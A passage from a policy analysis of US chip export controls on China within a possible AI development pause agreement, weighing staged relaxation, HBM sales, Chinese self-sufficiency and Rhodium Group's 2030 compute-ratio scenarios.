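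Washington could keep the controls until China signed, then relax them in stages as inspectors confirmed that it was complying. But relaxing them could make the agreement harder to keep. If chip sales gave China a quarter as much compute as the United States, catch-up time at the start of a pause would be between 6.0 and 7.6 months in Gan's model, close to the minimum for any agreement. The danger would be smaller if the chips went only to declared data centres, where inspectors could see how owners used them.

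Which concession Washington makes also matters. Beijing has shown more interest in HBM than in H200s. If the agreement failed, Washington could stop future HBM sales, but it could not take back memory already delivered or chipmaking machines it had let China buy.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Critics argue that the controls give the United States a short-term advantage but make the Chinese industry stronger later. The Cipher Brief says the controls bought time but pushed Chinese companies to build their own technology. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* attributes a similar view to Jensen Huang, who wants China to remain dependent on American compute. Ding adds that Chinese firms may reorganise their supply chains in ways that make future controls less effective.

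Anthropic replies that China was already trying to replace foreign chips. Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its main chip investment fund years before the October 2022 controls. The Carnegie Endowment reports signs that Beijing will make companies keep using Huawei's chips even if they can buy American ones. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, a former technology official in the Biden White House, says he thinks the race would be much closer if China had the chips as well as the talent and energy.

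These replies show that Beijing would have pursued self-sufficiency without the controls, but not that it would have succeeded as quickly. The controls could still have sped up an effort that began before them, as ASML's finance chief predicts the MATCH Act will do for Chinese lithography. Rhodium Group wrote in early 2025 that American policymakers seemed to accept faster self-sufficiency as a drawback of the controls.

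Rhodium Group's newer scenarios suggest roughly how large that effect would have to be. They compare American compute with all the compute available to Chinese firms in 2030, assuming no pause.

| American policy | Weak growth in Chinese chip production | Strong growth in Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with remote access through American cloud companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
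| Strict, well-enforced controls | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If strict controls turned weak Chinese growth into strong growth, the gap would be five to one under either policy. A smaller effect would still leave the United States further ahead with strict controls. These figures make it hard to argue that strict controls would backfire by 2030, because the controls would have to increase Chinese production very substantially just to cancel out their benefits.

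The claim is stronger over a longer period. Ding argues that if AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, an independent Chinese chip industry becomes a more serious drawback and the time gained from controls matters less. A long pause could have the same effect, because China would have more time to replace what it could not buy. The controls would also become less useful as leverage, so Washington would have reason to negotiate before then.

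AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise that would keep the American advantage fixed rather than maximize it. Washington would tie the quality of the chips it sold to the quality of those China could make. During a pause, this might reassure both sides about their relative positions. But China's total stock of chips would keep growing, so inspectors would still have to find cheating faster each year.
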